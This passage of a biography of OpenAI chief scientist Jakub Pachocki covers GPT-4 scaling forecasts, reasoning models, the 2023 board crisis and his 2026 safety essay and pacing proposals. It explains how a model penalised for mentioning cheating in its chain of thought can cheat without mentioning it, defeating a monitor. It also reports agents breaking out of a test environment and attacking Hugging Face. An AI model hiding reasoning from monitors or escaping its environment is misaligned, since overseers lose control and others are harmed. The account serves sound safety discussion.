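Here C is the amount of computation used in training, L(C) is the final loss, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the small runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because no model can predict text perfectly.

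An example with invented numbers shows how the forecast works. Suppose three small runs use a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the full computation, and end with losses of 1.796, 1.632 and 1.502. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.164 and the second by 0.130, about 79% as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 79% as much as the one before, the next four will lower it by about 0.103, 0.082, 0.065 and 0.052. The full run should then end with a loss of about 1.20.

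For GPT-4, the small runs used at most one ten-thousandth of the main run's computation. The team made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any of that run's results, and the prediction was highly accurate. The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the team also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. This time the smaller models used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Some other abilities were harder to predict. For example, larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones on one task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

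The method did not remove the uncertainty from large training runs. Pachocki wrote in 2026 that they are still experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

### RLSlow

GPT-4 was poor at the kind of contest in which Pachocki had made his name. Its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, was 392, which put it in the bottom 5% of participants. It also solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming.

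Models did better on such problems when they produced a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. But Pachocki thought GPT-4 was largely imitating how a person might reason, because it had learned to predict human text. He wanted models to find ways of thinking that worked for them. Reinforcement learning offered a way to do this. For example, a model can try a mathematics problem many times, and training can reward the attempts that reach the right answer without dictating the steps. The Dota project was similar, except that OpenAI Five started with random play, while a pretrained language model has already learned a great deal from text.

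The approach took a lot of bug fixing and some ideas from other researchers at OpenAI. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced Pachocki it would scale. The models began to reason in ways of their own, still in readable English. Pachocki and Sidor spent that night at the office. By his account in *An Alien Mind*, they were trying to grasp that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime and wondering how to alert people, rather than thinking about benchmark scores or products.

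This is a recollection from three years later, and Pachocki gives no figures for the results. The work clearly led to a product, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Altman credits the initial ideas to Pachocki, Sidor, Sutskever and "Lukasz", probably the OpenAI researcher Łukasz Kaiser.

Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI system called Q* that could solve certain mathematical problems. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* treats Q* as a forerunner of o1. Q* may have been the same work as RLSlow, but no one has publicly confirmed this.

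### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a board member, supported the decision. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Pachocki, Sidor and a third senior researcher, Aleksander Mądry, resigned that night.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new research group. Brockman publicly named Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry as part of its initial leadership. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. In a message to staff that OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman welcomed the three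 researchers back and said that Sutskever would leave the board.

These events are on the public record, but accounts of the part Pachocki's promotion played in them rely mostly on unnamed sources. Metz reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the promotion had raised Pachocki from below Sutskever to alongside him. People who knew Sutskever's thinking told Metz that he objected to a diminished role and worried that Altman was paying too little attention to the dangers of AI. In December, *Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by Mickle, Metz and colleagues, reported that Sutskever saw the promotion as a slight and told board members he might quit. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had threatened to quit "categorically false".

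The promotion may have made relations worse, but it was probably not the main cause of the dismissal. Sutskever testified under oath in 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, which means he began well before the promotion. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, Pachocki acknowledged some "dramatic moments" but said that gradual shifts in how OpenAI worked had changed it more.

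There is also no public sign of a lasting quarrel between Pachocki and Sutskever. When Sutskever left OpenAI on 14 May 2024, he praised Pachocki's research leadership. Pachocki wrote that Sutskever had introduced him to deep learning research and been his mentor.

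## Chief scientist, May 2024 to December 2026

OpenAI announced Pachocki's appointment and Sutskever's departure in the same notice on 14 May 2024. Altman told staff that each man was "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation" and that Pachocki would lead the company to "rapid and safe progress". By 2026 Pachocki was publicly arguing that AI might be advancing too quickly to be safe.

Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's researchers spend a lot of time working out which skills will matter most in the next few years, and how an ability learned in one area carries over to others. For example, he wrote that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it, but puts automated AI research and alignment first because they seem more urgent.

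### Reasoning models and the hidden chain of thought

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first product of the RLSlow work. Users saw only a summary of the model's chain of thought.

Pachocki's main reason for hiding the chain of thought concerns how training affects it. Suppose a model is rewarded when a program it writes passes a set of tests, and nobody grades its reasoning. If the model plans to cheat by recognising the tests and printing the expected answers, training doesn't discourage it from writing that plan down, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch it. If the trainers also penalise reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can earn full reward either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the monitor can no longer distinguish the two.

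OpenAI therefore tries not to grade the reasoning at all. It hid the reasoning from users to protect that rule in the long run. Customers who could read the raw text would presumably complain when it was rude or wrong, and OpenAI would come under pressure to train those faults away.

The secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's text. Pachocki says monitoring was the bigger priority throughout. But he wrote this two years after the release, and OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 listed user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring without ranking them. OpenAI would have hidden the text for any of these reasons, so one can't tell from the product which mattered most.

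The method is also inherently limited to the extra abilities a model gains by thinking in words. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss misbehavior that doesn't require such reasoning.

### AI at programming contests

OpenAI tested its reasoning models on the kind of contest problems Pachocki had worked on when he was young. In July 2025 an experimental model solved five of the six problems from the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In August an OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where Pachocki had won silver. Only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher than the system.

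The clearest result came in September at the ICPC World Finals, where OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5, which was already on sale, produced 11 of the accepted solutions, and an unreleased reasoning model solved the hardest problem. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically for the contest.

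A human won one of that year's matches, a ten-hour contest in Tokyo in July run by the Japanese site AtCoder. OpenAI's entry came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked on OpenAI Five. The problem had no known best answer, so entrants competed to find the best solution in the time allowed. This is a little closer to research than the ICPC, though the organisers still chose the problem and the scoring.

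### The automated AI researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI gave itself until September 2026 to build an "automated research intern" and until March 2028 to build an automated AI researcher. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The automated researcher would set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

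On 6 September 2026 OpenAI judged that it had met the first deadline. It published these figures for mid-August:

- The research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.
- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

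Kahn described the first figure as more than three days of research output for every human day, but it measures effort rather than output. An agent that spends a day on a dead end presumably adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. The spending figures also show only that researchers find the agents worth running, not how much faster the research goes.

OpenAI also reported limits. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over, and people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This fits the definition of an intern, but OpenAI wrote that definition and judged its own results against it. The 2028 target is much harder because it includes choosing what to work on.

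The same post acknowledged that OpenAI does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones.

### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on the same day, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. A few weeks earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

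Pachocki begins the essay's argument by describing AI as "grown more than designed", because it is made by repeating a simple adjustment a huge number of times. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the result, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully explain why the whole system acts as it does. Since the way AI is made is so unlike the process that produced human minds, he concludes that nobody can assume the outcome follows human principles. An AI can also be dangerous if it surpasses people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything.

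He then divides alignment into two kinds. Goal alignment means the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, which includes working out what the person wanted. Value alignment means it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar, whether or not it believes people are watching. He considers value alignment more important in the long run.

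The difficulty is generalisation, or how a model applies its training to new situations. Pachocki sees weaknesses in both of the main training methods. One uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for following written principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. The other method relies on pretraining, for example on text that encourages good conduct. Intensive goal-directed training afterwards can undo this, because the model may learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

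With no good theory of generalisation, OpenAI has to check its models by observation, and chain-of-thought monitoring has been its main bet. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less, for three reasons:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line around the reasoning it wants to leave alone.
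2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning, so there is less for a monitor to read.

He thinks this may be fixable, perhaps by training monitors that also have access to a network's internal workings. Until then, he expects limited confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress in general.

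Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is defence. He expects that other people's AI will attack computer systems and may help to engineer pathogens, and that stopping it will take powerful, aligned AI. But he doesn't accept this as an excuse for recklessness. He wants today's voluntary safety policies to become requirements that developers must meet before going further, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. In the meantime, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

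### Objections to the essay

OpenAI is still pursuing what its chief scientist warns about. Pachocki says that working towards RSI is the only way to stay at the frontier, and that he isn't calling faster AI research the right choice for the field as a whole. Every leading lab can give the same reason, and if they all act on it, none of them slows down. This reasoning better supports an agreement between labs, which he goes on to ask for. He also promises that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", but doesn't say what would trigger this. There is some evidence that OpenAI would keep this promise. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites a later statement by Altman and Brockman that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive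 disadvantage.

Kahn finds the essay's argument circular because its answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. This is only partly fair, since Pachocki wants to secure critical systems with the best models now available, which requires no further scaling. The criticism applies more strongly to alignment research. He doubts that anyone will soon develop a theory of generalisation without help from more powerful AI, and OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher and work on alignment with it. So the remedy depends on systems that he says people don't fully understand. He argues that alignment methods have usually come out of general AI progress. Training on human feedback made the early AI assistants possible, and reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. He would proceed in steps, building a safety case for each more capable system. But he doesn't explain how people would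 check alignment research done by a model whose reasoning they can no longer reliably monitor, which is probably the biggest gap in the plan.

A slowdown could also favour the companies already ahead, including OpenAI, by preserving their lead in customers and computing power. The essay does not address this. The costs of complying with mandatory audits would probably burden small developers more than large ones, although a limit on capability could stop the leaders first and let others catch up.

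### The open letter and a common limit

Pachocki had already supported a slowdown before the essay, when he signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). In the letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

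Any such effort needs a way to measure AI progress. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Suppose a model predicts a text of three tokens (words or word fragments) one at a time, and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by that root, or 4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

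Prediction is equivalent to compression. With an ideal code, tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take one, two and three bits to store. The average is two bits, and 2² = 4 is the perplexity again. Pachocki regards training better compressors as the main source of progress in AI, and most other techniques as ways to use them.

The GPT-4 team had forecast the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and OpenAI still measures loss on internal code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds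 to a probability of roughly 50%.

Under the proposal, each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed their statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of the November texts includes outside checks. That makes them weaker on enforcement than *An Alien Mind*, which named auditors and governments.

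Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of the rival lab Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises these drawbacks.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

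| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o1 scored far above GPT-4o at the same loss, and GPT-4.5 scored below o3 despite predicting text better. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

His second objection is that a lab can shift its loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Comparing labs is even harder because each measures loss on its own private code. They can't easily switch to public text, since a model may have trained on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that labs divide text into tokens differently. Measuring loss per character would fix that problem but not the others.

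Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Pachocki's essay supports this warning, as he had described how intense goal-directed training can teach a model to rationalise bad behaviour. But reinforcement learning improves a model partly through written reasoning, which a monitor can at least read. Better pretraining strengthens abilities that need no written reasoning, so a limit on loss would restrain one of the things making monitoring less reliable.

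A limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if a finding about reasoning models that anyone can download carries over to the leading closed models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The limit might slow progress less than that, because labs would shift their efforts to whatever it still allowed.

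Anthropic prefers to track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would be harder to game than a single number, though probably harder to agree on. Pachocki had allowed for other measurements alongside loss, so the two sides differ mainly on how much loss should count.

Pachocki returned to the subject in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that his greatest fear is "an arms race on AI" that leads to systems people cannot really control. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports him as saying that the monitoring OpenAI had added since the Hugging Face attack would not be enough, and that the industry should not train things it cannot control. He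 believed that labs wanted to slow down, but that any company that slowed down alone risked handing control of the technology to one that did not.
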